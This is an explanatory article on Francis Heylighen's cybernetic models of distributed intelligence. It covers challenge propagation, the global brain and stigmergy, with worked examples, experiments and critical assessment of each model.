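# Francis Heylighen's models of distributed intelligence: challenge propagation and stigmergy

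## What were Heylighen's models meant to explain?

Francis Heylighen (born 1960) is a Belgian cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). For some thirty years he has applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication in complex systems, to the question of how people and machines linked by the Internet could together solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Between 2012 and 2017 he set out two models of how this might work. In challenge propagation, agents pass problems and opportunities to each other until someone has dealt with them. In stigmergy, agents coordinate without addressing each other, because the traces of one agent's work prompt the next agent to act.

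Much of the thinking behind both models goes back to the Principia Cybernetica Project, an attempt to develop an evolutionary philosophy collaboratively over the Internet. The Russian-American computer scientist Valentin Turchin founded it with the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn in 1989, and Heylighen joined a year later. He took from it the concept that organizes most of his later work, the metasystem transition. In this transition, separate systems become parts of a larger, coordinated system with its own level of control, as single cells did when they became multicellular organisms. Turchin predicted in 1977 that humans would make the same transition, joined into a global superbeing by direct connections between their nervous systems.

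### From metaphor to model

Heylighen calls the outcome of such a transition the global brain, meaning the intelligence that emerges from all the people and machines that the Internet connects. He sometimes uses the name for the network itself, as in *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society* (Heylighen and Lenartowicz, 2017), which compares the network to a nervous system for society. In an interview with the mathematician Ben Goertzel on the website of the think tank IEET, he said that whenever a person or group needs to act and does not know how, the global brain would suggest a range of approaches, much as a search engine returns a ranked list of pages.

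Goertzel asked whether this would take away people's freedom. Heylighen answered that they would keep as much as they wanted, since anyone could scroll past the first suggestion or examine the reasons for it. Goertzel pointed out that Google does not disclose how it ranks pages, and Heylighen agreed that commercial secrecy was a major obstacle. This concession weakens his answer about freedom, which depends partly on people being able to inspect the reasons. Michael Peters, in *Wiring the global brain* (2019), raised a related worry about ownership. Technology companies increasingly own the undersea cables that carry the Internet's traffic, and Heylighen's account leaves this out.

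The idea that society resembles a living thing is much older than the Internet. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011), Heylighen sorted his predecessors into three traditions. Organicists such as Herbert Spencer compared society to a body and tended to overlook conflict between its members. Encyclopedists such as Paul Otlet and H. G. Wells wanted to collect all knowledge in one system and trusted too much in central planning. Emergentists such as Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected a higher consciousness to arise from ever denser communication, but didn't say how. One emergentist argument was based on a comparison between the brain's supposed 10 billion neurons and a world population approaching 10 billion. Heylighen replied that the usual estimate is now closer to 100 billion neurons, and that the comparison was only a coarse analogy.

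In an earlier article, *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, Heylighen complained that no proposal he had read explained clearly how the network would learn, think, solve problems and discover new concepts. Another difficulty came from evolutionary biology, where transitions from competing individuals to a cooperating whole are rare because free riders can profit from the efforts of others without contributing. In 1995, Heylighen and the social scientist Donald Campbell suggested that pressure to conform restrains free riders. He later argued that knowledge, unlike food or fuel, does not run out when people share it, so nobody has a reason to withhold their contributions from a network that pools what people already do for their own purposes. This argument applies well to a web of documents, but less well to labour and goods, which people use up.

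### The learning web of 1996

Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen proposed a first mechanism in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (1996). Turchin had also described the evolution of nervous systems as a series of metasystem transitions, from fixed reflexes to learning and then to thinking, and Heylighen and Bollen argued that the computer network was about to go through the same stages. The Web already worked as an associative memory, since pages linked to related pages, but only human authors could add or change the links. Heylighen and Bollen wanted links to grow stronger when many users followed them and weaker when few did. They based this on Hebb's rule, the principle that connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active together. Such a web learns in the limited sense that its link strengths come to reflect how people use it.

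The companion paper by Bollen and Heylighen (1996), *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, reports an experiment. They put 150 frequent English nouns on a server, gave the links between them small random strengths, and invited Internet users to browse. A visitor saw one word with its ten strongest links and clicked on the word that seemed most closely associated with it. After each click a program adjusted the strengths, where S(A,B) is the strength of the link from word A to word B:

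- Frequency: a move from A to B adds 1 to S(A,B).
- Transitivity: a move from A to B and on to C adds 0.5 to S(A,C).
- Symmetry: a move from A to B adds 0.3 to S(B,A).

When a visitor goes from "dog" to "cat" to "mouse", the two links on the path gain 1 each, the two reverse links gain 0.3 each, and the shortcut from "dog" to "mouse" gains 0.5. Transitivity and symmetry bring new candidates into the visible list, and frequency then determines which ones stay.

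Bollen and Heylighen ran the experiment twice, with more than 600 participants each time, and used the symmetry rule only in the second run. In their published example, the links from "mind" led at first to random words such as "table", "order" and "party". After 600 clicks across the whole network, "thought" and "idea" headed the list, and they still did after 4,200. By about 2,500 clicks, most words had joined clusters of related words. A later analysis of the second run found nine clusters, including one for time and one for family and home. The clusters of the two runs overlapped by 76 per cent despite different random starts and different participants, but Bollen and Heylighen warned that two runs were too few to prove the result stable.

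They also found that visitors preferred words near the top of the list, so a link that had risen tended to rise further. In the first run, almost all paths ended in a single cluster, and words outside it stayed poorly connected. The symmetry rule eased this problem by creating links back out of the cluster.

So local rules could produce an order that most English speakers would recognize, without anyone surveying the whole network. But nobody in the experiment had a problem to solve, and no task passed from one visitor to another. For problem-solving, Heylighen and Bollen proposed a search method called spreading activation. A program gives each page a starting score for its relevance to a question, passes that score along the links in proportion to their strength, and adds up what arrives at each page. For example, if a dog keeps licking a mirror, its owner may want to know whether it is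 ill. A search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" may find nothing, but activation that spreads to "animal", "touching" and "glass" could reach a page about animals that like to touch glass. This method is recognizably a forerunner of challenge propagation, because something travels through a weighted network until it reaches an answer. But here it travels between documents, which have no needs or abilities of their own.

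### The Global Brain Institute and its vocabulary

Heylighen got the means to build a fuller model in 2012, when he founded the Global Brain Institute (GBI) at the VUB and became its first director. According to the Center Leo Apostel (CLEA), the interdisciplinary centre that houses the institute, a substantial donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation made it possible. Milner is a technology investor who had given talks on the global brain. Peters lists the institute's four stated aims as developing a theory of the global brain as a long-term vision of the information society, building a mathematical and simulation model of its dynamics, surveying the social and technical developments that affect it, and investigating its consequences for areas such as education, democracy, peace and sustainability.

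The second aim occupied much of the early work. In the abstract of a 2013 seminar, *Foundations for a Mathematical Model of the Global Brain*, Heylighen stated the guiding assumption that the network keeps getting better at routing the right information to the right people, because useful connections grow stronger and counterproductive ones fade. The people in the model try to maximize their own benefit. Heylighen wanted to see how they could form groups that gain more together than their members would separately, a milder form of the free-rider question.

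In his slides on *The Problem of Coordination in Self-Organizing Systems*, Heylighen defines an agent as an elementary component that acts on its environment in response to the conditions it experiences. Examples include a person who puts on a coat in the cold and a heater with a thermostat. He extends the term to molecules and calls all agents goal-directed, but only in the sense that their actions lead towards some stable end state. He has since become stricter about what counts as goal-directed, and in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a paper on the values of language models, he denies that atoms, billiard balls or rivers qualify. The change makes little difference to challenge propagation, whose agents are mainly people, organizations and programs.

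The simplest description of what an agent does is a condition-action rule of the form "if condition X holds, perform action Y." A driver who stops at a red light follows such a rule without needing to know the city's traffic plan.

Heylighen calls the appearance of overall order from local interactions, without a central controller, self-organization. For example, pedestrians in a crowded passage step aside to avoid oncoming people and soon form lanes that none of them intended. Order alone is not intelligence, because a crowd walking in lanes has solved only the problem of getting through the passage.

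In *The Global Brain*, a 2015 talk, Heylighen defines distributed intelligence as a problem-solving ability that lies in no single person or computer but emerges from coordinated interactions between many people and their technology. A medical diagnosis often works like this. The family doctor notices a symptom, a laboratory tests the blood and a radiologist reads the scan, and none of them could have reached the diagnosis alone.

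Heylighen expects such an ability to improve through the reinforcement of useful links. Someone who gets good advice from a neighbour about a leaking tap will ask her again next time, and will stop asking a relative who gave bad advice. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), Heylighen points to a much larger example on the web, Google's PageRank, which uses the links inserted by countless independent authors to rank pages and so helps other people find useful ones.

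### The coordination problem

Heylighen's models were meant to explain how agents that each know only part of a situation can gain from working together. Putting many agents together does not by itself make them more capable than one, because they may duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.

A designer could train the system by deciding what it should do as a whole, rewarding the connections that help and suppressing those that do not. Heylighen sees a difficulty with this when agents do different jobs at different times and places, because it is hard to tell whose contribution earned the reward. The alternative is to let the agents discover an effective pattern among themselves. He breaks that pattern down into four ingredients. He takes some of his examples from the building trades, and all four ingredients are present in the construction of a single house.

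Alignment means that the agents pursue the same goal and do not obstruct each other, so the builders work from the same plans and use the same measurements. Division of labour determines who does what, so the roofer, the plumber and the electrician each do the work they know. Workflow determines when each task is done and how unfinished work passes from one agent to the next, since the painter cannot start on a wall until the plasterer has finished it. Aggregation combines the separate results, in this case into a house someone can live in.

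On most building sites, a contractor coordinates the work. Heylighen wanted to explain what could take the contractor's place when there are billions of agents and nobody is in charge. His answer for alignment is fairly detailed. Two agents find by trial and error a way of acting that benefits both, and they repeat it. Others join, and the process speeds up as the group grows, until everyone follows the same convention, such as driving on the same side of the road.

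The other three ingredients need additional mechanisms, and the slides list three candidates: stigmergy, strengthening links between agents that often work together, and passing rewards back from the agent that delivers a solution to the agents that helped it. Heylighen observes that ant algorithms, which imitate foraging ants, already combine stigmergy with link strengthening, and he wonders whether an ideal system would use all three mechanisms.

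Heylighen also adopts the journalist James Surowiecki's conditions for collective intelligence. One of them is independence, which means that no person or subgroup should be able to bias the result. The link strengthening in Heylighen's plan works against independence because it makes each choice depend on earlier ones. The 1996 word experiment had shown this effect on a small scale, when early clicks moved a word up the list and its position then attracted more clicks.

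### The main papers, 2012 to 2017

- 2012: *Challenge Propagation: A New Paradigm for Modeling Distributed Intelligence*, the GBI's first working paper, introduced the challenge, a situation that invites an agent to act because acting brings more benefit than not acting.
- 2012: *Foundations for a Mathematical Model of the Global Brain*, by Heylighen, Busseniers, Veitas, Vidal and Weinbaum, specified the components of the model for computer simulation.
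- 2013: *From Human Computation to the Global Brain* placed human computation, in which people carry out steps of a computing task, within the wider growth of distributed intelligence.
- 2014: *Challenge Propagation: Towards a Theory of Distributed Intelligence and the Global Brain*, the journal article, moved the focus from the individual problem-solver to the challenge and its path through an unlimited number of agents.
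- 2016: *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism* appeared in two parts. Heylighen defined stigmergy and its components in the first, and treated its varieties and evolution in the second.
- 2016: *The offer network protocol*, online in December, supplied mathematical foundations for offer networks, a proposed system that matches what agents offer with what others need, without money.
- 2017: *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand* connected offer networks with the sharing economy.
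- 2017: Heylighen and Lenartowicz introduced a special issue of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* on the political, economic and philosophical sides of the global brain.

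## How does a challenge travel through a network of agents?

A challenge is a situation in which an agent does better by acting than by doing nothing. In *Mind outside Brain*, Heylighen and Beigi (2018) divide challenges into positive and negative ones. A tasty treat is a positive challenge because eating it brings the agent closer to something it wants. A poisonous snake is a negative one because an agent that stays put may end up much worse off. Few people enjoy paying a tax bill, but it is a challenge because not paying is worse. Yesterday's lost football match may be painful, but it is not a challenge because nothing anyone does will change the score.

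Acting changes the situation. If the agent solves the whole problem or uses up the whole opportunity, nothing remains to act on, and the challenge is fully relaxed. Often a single agent can do only part of this. In Heylighen and Beigi's example, an architect can draw a house but cannot build it alone. The finished plan is a new situation that prompts a contractor to act. The challenge has moved from one agent to another, and it keeps moving until someone completes the work.

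Heylighen's 2014 article in *Collective Intelligence*, an issue of the *Spanda Journal* edited by Momo, starts from the idea that a challenge travels through a space of agents. Standard theories of problem solving instead follow a single agent that searches through possible situations for a route to its goal, as a chess player considers moves and replies until she finds a winning line. Someone who finds an unfamiliar mushroom could study mycology, or she could post a photograph to a forum, where one reader rules out the common species, another recognizes the genus and a third has picked the same mushroom himself.

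With this reversal, the main question becomes who should receive the challenge next, rather than what an agent should try next. The theory takes each agent's skills as given and describes how well the network brings them together, so it does little to explain how the third reader recognized the mushroom.

### From states to challenges

The most similar idea comes from Edwin Hutchins, an American cognitive anthropologist who studied how navy crews navigate large ships. One sailor sights a landmark and reports its bearing, another writes the number down, and a third draws it as a line on the chart. Hutchins described such teamwork as the propagation of state, in which the state of one person or instrument shapes what it passes on, and this changes the state of the next. Because each state is one of many possible states, it carries information, and an observer can analyse the whole crew as a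 system that processes information.

Heylighen and Beigi consider this adequate if cognition is only complex information processing, but they also want to include what agents desire. A bearing of 120 degrees is the same number for everyone on board. An officer who realizes that the ship is heading for a sandbank sees a danger that calls for immediate action, while a passenger may not care. Heylighen and Beigi therefore replace "state" with "challenge", which covers how far a situation helps or hinders the agent who meets it.

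The theory needs this addition because its links should grow when they are useful, and calling a link useful requires saying what somebody gains from it. But the addition also makes the theory harder to check, because an observer can't record a benefit directly, as Hutchins could record what the sailors said and plotted.

### The formal model of 2012

The specification that Heylighen and four colleagues wrote in 2012 represents a situation by a vector, a list of numbers in which each number measures one feature of what an agent faces. Each agent also has a need vector, which lists the values it would like those features to have. The process then has five steps:

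1. Subtracting the agent's need vector from the situation vector gives the challenge.
2. The agent processes the challenge. A processing matrix, a table of numbers that turns one vector into another, represents its skills, and the outcome is a new situation.
3. The amount by which the challenge has shrunk is the agent's benefit.
4. The remainder passes to another agent, with a probability that depends on the strength of the link between them.
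5. If the receiver also gains a benefit, that link grows stronger.

In his 2013 seminar abstract, Heylighen explained that the remainder is worth passing on because it can still benefit other agents. An agent has limited abilities and particular needs, so it will not extract every benefit that a challenge contains.

The vector definition of a challenge is slightly broader than the verbal one. Subtracting needs from the situation measures how far an agent is from what it wants, whether or not the agent can do anything about the difference. A tenant who doesn't know how to fix a broken boiler has a large challenge in this sense, but gains nothing by working on it alone. The broader definition suits a theory of propagation because people who can't solve a problem themselves have the most reason to pass it on.

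### A worked example

In an invented example, the members of a club share a clubhouse, and three numbers describe their situation. The leaking roof scores −4. The heating scores 0 because it is just as everyone wants it. A spare room scores 2, its value to whoever puts it to use. All needs are zero, so the challenge is the same vector as the situation, (−4, 0, 2). If intensity is the sum of the numbers without their signs, which may not be the measure in the specification, it is 4 + 0 + 2 = 6.

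Agent A repairs half the damage to the roof and has no use for the room. This leaves the challenge at (−2, 0, 2), with an intensity of 4, so A's benefit is 2. A can now pass the remainder to B or to C. B, who organizes events, can cut the unused value of the room to a quarter. C, a roofer who also needs somewhere to store tools, can cut the remaining damage to a quarter and the unused value of the room to a half.

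| Who acts | Situation afterwards | Intensity left | Benefit of the last agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 0, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| A, then B | (−2, 0, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| A, then C | (−0.5, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 2.5 |

C gains more than B from what A passes on, so the link from A to C grows more than the link from A to B. If growth is proportional to benefit, the link to C grows by five units for every three that the link to B grows. The next time A has a similar challenge to pass on, C is more likely to receive it, even if A knows nothing about roofing.

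If each link has only a single strength, A learns who tends to be helpful but not what they are helpful with. Suppose, in the same example, that the roof is sound and only the spare room is left to deal with, so the challenge is (0, 0, 2). B would now gain 1.5 and C only 1, but A would still favour C because A's link to C is stronger.

### Shared goods, queues and moods

In the clubhouse, whatever one agent uses is no longer available to the next. The 2012 specification calls such components rival and contrasts them with non-rival ones, which keep their value after use. A sandwich is rival, but a recipe is not, because other cooks can still use it. If the third component in the example had been non-rival, B could have gained 1.5 from it and still passed on the full 2.

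Information is the obvious non-rival good, but sharing it still uses resources. In the comments on *Towards a Global Brain* (2014), the web page of a talk Heylighen gave at a summer school, one person pointed out that information takes up physical storage, and another added that bandwidth is limited. Someone defending the theory replied that such limits exist, but are so remote compared with the scarcity of gold or caviar that most information is nearly free in practice.

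The attention of the people who handle the information is a tighter limit. In the model, an agent that receives several challenges keeps them in a queue. Strong links therefore have a drawback that the worked example leaves out. Agents who gain the most from what they receive will also receive the most, and a roofer with a long waiting list may be a worse choice than a slightly less skilled one who can come tomorrow.

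Agents also have an "IQ", so they can differ in ability, and a "mood", so their readiness to act can change over time. Both names are borrowed from human psychology, but they do not imply that a program in the network thinks or feels as a person does.

### What the links learn

A commenter on the talk page doubted that the network would reinforce useful links, given how much spam and unverified information people pass on. The commenter also asked whether there could be "collective stupidity" as well. The reply was that nobody benefits from spam, so receivers lose trust in whoever sent it.

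The strength of a link depends on the benefit the receiver experiences, which can differ from both truth and long-term welfare. This works against spam, which most people recognize and dislike, but less well against a false story that people enjoy. Someone who wants to hear that her favourite food prevents cancer will be pleased with an article that says so, and her link to the friend who sent it will grow stronger. She may find out years later that the claim was wrong, after the link has had plenty of time to strengthen.

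### An inference that nobody makes alone

Heylighen and Beigi use an office to show how a network could know something that none of its members knows. A client calls John with request U. John knows that U is a case of V, but nothing else about V, so he passes the request to Ann. Ann knows that a crucial part of V is W, and that Barbara is the expert on W. Barbara sees that W entails X, which is a matter for Tom's department. Tom recommends action Y, and Jane carries it out.

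For example, at an electricity company, U might stand for a customer's flickering lights, V for a fault in the local supply, W for the neighbourhood transformer, X for overheating, and Y for replacing a cooling fan. Together, the employees get from the flickering lights to replacing the fan, although none of them could have made the whole inference alone.

If Barbara is working in a different office and does not answer her usual telephone, Ann cannot reach her, and the client gets no answer. Yet all five people still work there and have the same expertise. Heylighen and Beigi conclude that the connections are part of the organization's knowledge.

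The example shows that no one person has all the knowledge. It is less clear that the knowledge goes beyond what everyone knows together, since John has to know that Ann understands V, and Ann has to know that Barbara understands W. Even the broken link could be described as Ann not knowing Barbara's new number. Heylighen and Beigi's example of logarithms is a better case for knowledge outside the head. Before calculators, people in an office could look up the logarithm of almost any number in a book of tables that none of them had memorized.

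The office chain also seems more fragile than Heylighen's networks should be. The theory's defence on the talk page was that self-organizing networks recover from local damage because other parts take over. In the office, that can happen only if a second colleague knows about W, so that Ann can try her instead. Otherwise, the chain stays broken until Ann happens to meet Barbara in the coffee room, which is how Heylighen and Beigi suggest the two might discover the problem. Another commenter expected some members of a network to be hubs that are hard to do without.

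Applying the 2012 rules to the office example raises a more serious difficulty. John, Ann, Barbara and Tom all do their part, but the lights keep flickering until Jane replaces the fan. If benefit means less flickering, the first four gain nothing and the links between them do not grow, however well each chose the next person. A modeller could avoid this by treating uncertainty as part of the challenge, so that each step in the inference reduces it. Another solution is to pass part of Jane's reward back along the chain, a mechanism Heylighen lists in his slides on coordination.

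### Whose challenge is it?

A snake is a danger only to someone it could bite. For a single agent, the need vector determines what counts as a challenge, but a society does not have one set of needs. It is therefore not obvious whose challenges Heylighen's global brain tackles, or who decides that one of them has been solved.

The reply on the talk page was that needs are subjective and differ between agents, though they tend to be variations on a common default. The distributed intelligence succeeds if all agents satisfy their own needs, so the collective need is "the greatest happiness for the greatest number". In the model's terms, this suggests adding up all the agents' benefits.

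This answer avoids treating the group as a person with its own wishes, but it combines two standards that can conflict, because the total benefit can rise while some agents go without. The clubhouse shows this on a small scale. After A's repairs, B and C could both work on what is left, and the final intensity would be 0.75 whoever went first. If B goes first, B gains 1.5 and C gains 1.75. If C goes first, C gains 2.5 and B gains 0.75. The total is 3.25 in both cases, so it doesn't show that B gains twice as much by going first.

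Average fitness doesn't show how much agents differ. In a simulation in *Hierarchical organization versus self-organization* (Busseniers, 2014), agents that adapted to their neighbours reached the highest mean fitness in a hierarchical network, but fitness also varied most between agents in that network.

Conflict is a bigger problem than unequal shares. A farmer who drains a wet field into a stream relaxes his own challenge, but may create a new one by flooding the village downstream. If we judge the result by total benefit, the flood is acceptable whenever the extra harvest is worth more than the damage. This also assumes that someone can measure the farmer's gain and the villagers' loss on the same scale. Link learning doesn't help either, because the water still reaches the villagers if they stop trusting the farmer. One commenter asked whom the global brain would benefit, and argued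 that values cannot align in all cases, so any realistic scenario must allow for conflict.

Heylighen was also willing to treat the collective as a subject in its own right. In a signed comment, he described feeling as readiness for what may come next, combined with an evaluation of it as good or bad. On this view, a global brain could have something equivalent to feelings, and he offered measurements of mood on Twitter as a very preliminary example. His former student Bollen had found that a positive mood there predicted a rise in the stock market. A critic replied that this explains readiness but not *felt* readiness, which a mind requires. Even if Heylighen is right, the original question remains, because a global brain could be content while many of its members are not.

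Heylighen and Beigi define an organization's collective desire as the attractor of its overall course of action, meaning a state that a system reaches from many starting points and then tends to stay in. This definition does not involve adding up members' benefits, and people do not always want the state they end up in. When the front rows at a concert stand up to see better, the rows behind must stand too, and soon everyone is standing with no better view than before. By this definition, the audience collectively desires to stand, although almost everyone would rather sit.

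Busseniers (2018), in *Self-organization versus hierarchical organization*, a doctoral thesis that Heylighen supervised, warns that people who work together to reach their goals can create a higher-level system, which can acquire goals that have little to do with theirs. Busseniers proposes that the members oppose any hierarchy or coercion as soon as it begins, so that no power grows too large. The nearest equivalent in challenge propagation is the weakening of links that bring no benefit, which protects only agents that have someone else to turn to.

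## How can traces in a shared environment coordinate work?

In challenge propagation, an agent that cannot finish a job has to find another agent to pass it to, but termites repairing a damaged nest do not. They wander around dropping loads of mud here and there, and the colony still ends up with columns and arches. The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé explained this in 1959 with a mechanism he called stigmergy, from the Greek for "stimulus" and "work".

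*A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) describes the puzzle that Grassé faced as a "coordination paradox", in which each insect seems to work alone but the colony's activities look coordinated. This is a paradox only if coordination requires an overseer, a shared plan or direct communication between the workers.

Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, recounts Grassé's observations of termites building a nest. The first loads of mud land more or less at random. A small heap then stimulates passing termites to add to it, so heaps grow into columns, which eventually meet in arches. The termites get their information from the half-built nest and need none from each other. A rule of adding mud where there is mud explains why heaps grow, but not why they turn into arches instead of one large pile. Restating the account on his Substack in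 *Stigmergy* (2026), Heylighen adds that termites also take account of local cues such as texture and chemical traces.

Until about 1990, few people outside insect research used the concept of stigmergy. Jean-Louis Deneubourg, an insect specialist, also belonged to the chemist Ilya Prigogine's group in Brussels, which studied complex systems in general. Researchers there recognized stigmergy as a form of self-organization, which meant that it might also occur in systems without insects.

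### From first deposit to trail

In *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism* (2015), the preprint of the two 2016 papers, Heylighen defines stigmergy as indirect coordination in which the trace an action leaves in a medium stimulates a later action. The definition's five components are action, agent, medium, trace and coordination, all of which are present when ants fetch food.

The action is walking home from the food while releasing pheromone, a chemical that other ants can smell. The agent is the ant, which follows a condition-action rule, roughly "if there is a trail, follow it". The rule works the same way whoever laid the trail. The medium is the ground, which the ants must be able to mark and sense. A stream would not work as a medium because it would carry the pheromone away. The trace is the pheromone trail. The result is coordination, as dozens of foragers head for the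 same food although they may never have met.

Ants that follow the trail and find food add more pheromone on their way back, which attracts more ants. Meanwhile, the pheromone evaporates. Suppose returning ants add 10 units a minute and a tenth of the pheromone evaporates each minute. The trail then levels off at 100 units, where gain and loss are equal. When the food runs out and the ants stop adding to the trail, less than half is left after seven minutes and about 4 per cent after half an hour. Without evaporation, ants would keep visiting places where the food had run out.

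Ants on a short route complete more trips in the same time than ants on a long one, so the short route collects more pheromone. Heylighen slightly overstates the result when he describes it as an efficient network that connects the nest to all the major food sources by the shortest routes. If a long route already has a strong trail when a shorter one opens up, the ants may keep to the long one. The 1996 word experiment had the same weakness. It also fits the definition of stigmergy, since each visitor's clicks changed what later visitors saw.

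### Varieties of stigmergy

In *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism II*, Heylighen (2016) classifies cases of stigmergy by five aspects. Each aspect varies by degree, so a case can lie anywhere between two extremes. The examples below illustrate the extremes, and only some are Heylighen's.

| Aspect | Insects | People |
|---|---|---|
| One agent or many | A solitary wasp builds a nest; termites build a mound | A writer revises her own draft; many editors revise an encyclopedia article |
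| The work itself or a separate marker | Mud on a column; a pheromone trail | A paragraph in a draft; a note asking for a reference |
| Quantitative or qualitative | A stronger trail attracts more ants; each stage of a nest triggers a different action | A higher rating attracts more readers; each gap in a text calls for a different addition |
| Lasting or transient | Dried mud; pheromone that evaporates | A published article; a whiteboard that someone wipes every evening |
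| Open to many or to few | A trail that any passing nestmate can follow; a nest that only its builder visits | A public web page; a document shared within one working group |

Termites show why the second aspect is a matter of degree. They are thought to mix pheromone into their mud, so a fresh deposit is both part of the wall and a signal to build there. In *Collective Thinking* (2026), another Substack essay, Heylighen recommends that people leave short notes such as "clarify" or "add example" in an unfinished text. He compares these notes to pheromones because they draw attention to work that still needs doing.

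The third aspect, which comes from Theraulaz and Bonabeau, is whether stigmergy is quantitative or qualitative. In quantitative stigmergy, more of the same stimulus makes the same response more likely, while in qualitative stigmergy, a different stimulus produces a different response. *Cultural-Historical Perspectives on Collective Intelligence* (2022) describes human counterparts of both. People rate existing solutions in the quantitative case, and in the qualitative case they respond in their own ways to a solution that someone has left unfinished.

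The clearest case of qualitative stigmergy is a solitary wasp of the genus *Paralastor*, which builds a nest with a mud funnel in five stages. The first stage, a round hole, triggers the first building action, whose result triggers the second, and so on until the funnel is complete. The wasp doesn't need a plan or a memory of what it has done, because the state of the mud determines what it does next.

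An experimenter can confirm this by making a round hole in the top of an almost finished mud funnel. The wasp starts again from the first stage and builds a second funnel on top of the first. This is stronger evidence than watching an undisturbed wasp build a nest, which would look the same if the wasp had a plan. The experiment also shows the weakness of relying on traces alone, since a wasp that remembered the last hour's work would not have made the mistake.

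### From one wasp to many

Heylighen uses the same wasp to explain how stigmergy could have evolved. Following a suggestion by Theraulaz and Bonabeau, he imagines a second wasp finding the half-built nest. It responds to the mud exactly as the first would, because neither remembers who built what. If the finished nest has room for both, they have cooperated without any change to their inherited building rules. If the nest also consists of repeatable modules, as the nests of social wasps do, any number of wasps can join in.

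Adding workers of the same kind only makes the work faster or the result bigger. A better result requires workers with different skills, who can divide the labour. More workers also get in each other's way, so Heylighen proposes that each keep some distance from obstacles, including other workers. He describes wolves surrounding their prey in the same way, with each wolf moving towards the prey and away from the other wolves.

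This route from solitary to joint building is plausible but imagined. It explains how cooperation could begin with almost no sacrifice, but a wasp that moves into the nest without building anything would do even better than the two builders. *Stigmergy as a universal coordination mechanism II* cites Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, in which herders each gain by adding another animal to a shared pasture until they have ruined it. Bare patches in the grass are traces that every herder can see, but seeing them gives no individual herder a reason to stop adding animals.

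Heylighen applies the same idea to thinking. A person who writes "buy milk" on a list no longer has to remember it, because the list will prompt the action later. In the abstract of an early seminar that Vidal announced on a mailing list, Heylighen called the environment a shared external memory. His examples included "GTD" (Getting Things Done), a productivity method in which people keep their tasks on lists, and the blackboard architecture, in which separate computer programs work on a problem by reading and changing a common store of partial results.

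The second 2016 paper also cites *The Extended Mind*, in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. Stigmergy doesn't require this, since a shopping list coordinates what someone does in the morning and afternoon whether or not it is part of her mind. Heylighen makes the much bolder claim that human cognition and cooperation might never have evolved without stigmergy, but the wasp story shows at most that stigmergy could have helped.

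### What "universal" claims

According to Heylighen, stigmergy makes complex coordinated activity possible without planning, control, communication, simultaneous presence or even awareness of the other agents. He calls it universal because he finds it in so many places, from chemical reactions to Wikipedia. Some coordination is not stigmergic, however. In his 2026 restatement, he gives the example of flocking birds, which adjust directly to their neighbours and leave nothing behind for later birds to find.

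The wolves are harder to classify. They respond to the prey's position, which their own movements change, but they also watch each other and must be present at the same time. Communication is another doubtful item on the list. An ant's trail has no use except to influence ants, so it is natural to call it a message, unusual only in that the ant doesn't address it to anyone.

Heylighen illustrates the case against planning with a joke about two workers in a park. One digs a row of holes and the other fills them in. A pensioner asks whether this is a waste of effort and learns that the man who plants the trees is off today. If the second worker had responded to the holes instead of the plan, he would have noticed that they were empty.

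Traces may not coordinate every kind of task equally well. Heylighen describes the Noosphere Lab, an event where about thirty anonymous participants edited one Google document at the same time, with some broad guidelines but no leader or assigned tasks. In two one-hour experiments, they wrote a story from scratch and a discussion paper on stigmergy. They found it hard to keep track of the story's plot while characters appeared and changed all over the document. The discussion paper was easier to write, but it had repetitions, gaps and inconsistent terminology.

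Heylighen concludes that stigmergy works best when a task divides into fairly independent parts, as in the modular nest that any number of wasps could join. The experiment gives only weak support for this, because the participants had already developed ideas for the discussion paper while preparing for the event, whereas the story writers had not prepared. The experiment also had no comparison group that wrote the same texts after a meeting. Such a group would matter because Heylighen recommends shared documents partly to avoid letting an early remark steer a whole meeting, and an early paragraph can steer a document in the same way.

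### A trace as a challenge

Challenges and traces both prompt agents to act, so one could join the two models by treating a trace as a challenge that someone leaves for whoever comes across it. In the clubhouse, A could pin a note about the roof to the noticeboard instead of choosing between B and C. C could then read it and fetch her tools, even if A doesn't know she is a roofer. In the office, Barbara or anyone else with the same expertise could have found the client's request on a shared list, even when Ann could not reach Barbara.

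With a noticeboard, nobody in particular is responsible for the roof, and two roofers may turn up on the same morning. Heylighen expects that if one agent fails to act on the medium, another will sooner or later, but a leaking roof can do more damage the longer it waits. Sending the challenge along a link is quicker if the sender has learned who is likely to help, so a system might use links for urgent or specialized work and traces for the rest.

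Heylighen has come close to combining the two models. In *Collective Intelligence and its Implementation on the Web* (1999), he proposed a "collective mental map", an external memory that everyone can read and change, and that represents the states of a problem, the possible actions and the preferences among them. His 2014 article on challenge propagation treats the Internet as a collection of "meeting grounds" where agents exchange challenges. In *Collective Thinking*, he observes that a trace, such as an open question or the description of a software bug, may specify work to be done. But he doesn't call these traces challenges, and in his summary of his research he lists tackling challenges and coordinating through stigmergy as separate interests.

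Treating every trace as a challenge is therefore an interpretation, and it does not hold in all cases. The hole the experimenter made in the wasp's funnel stimulated a whole round of building but brought the wasp none of the benefit that acting on a challenge is supposed to bring. A challenge also need not be a trace. A poisonous snake on the path is a challenge to a hiker, although no earlier action put it there. The two concepts overlap most in deliberate human work, where people leave bug reports and unfinished drafts in the hope that someone will find it worthwhile to continue the work.

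### Wikipedia and Linux

Wikipedia is Heylighen's favourite human example. He describes reading an article, noticing a mistake and correcting it, after which the next reader may correct him. On his account, contributors do not assign tasks or negotiate who writes what.

There are serious objections to this description. An editor can do almost anything with a paragraph, whereas a termite has only a few fixed responses to mud. The editor usually has a purpose and some idea of what the whole article should look like, much like a homeowner adding a room to an old house. Most articles also contain little more than what individual editors put in, so it is doubtful that anything emerges from their edits the way an arch emerges from heaps of mud.

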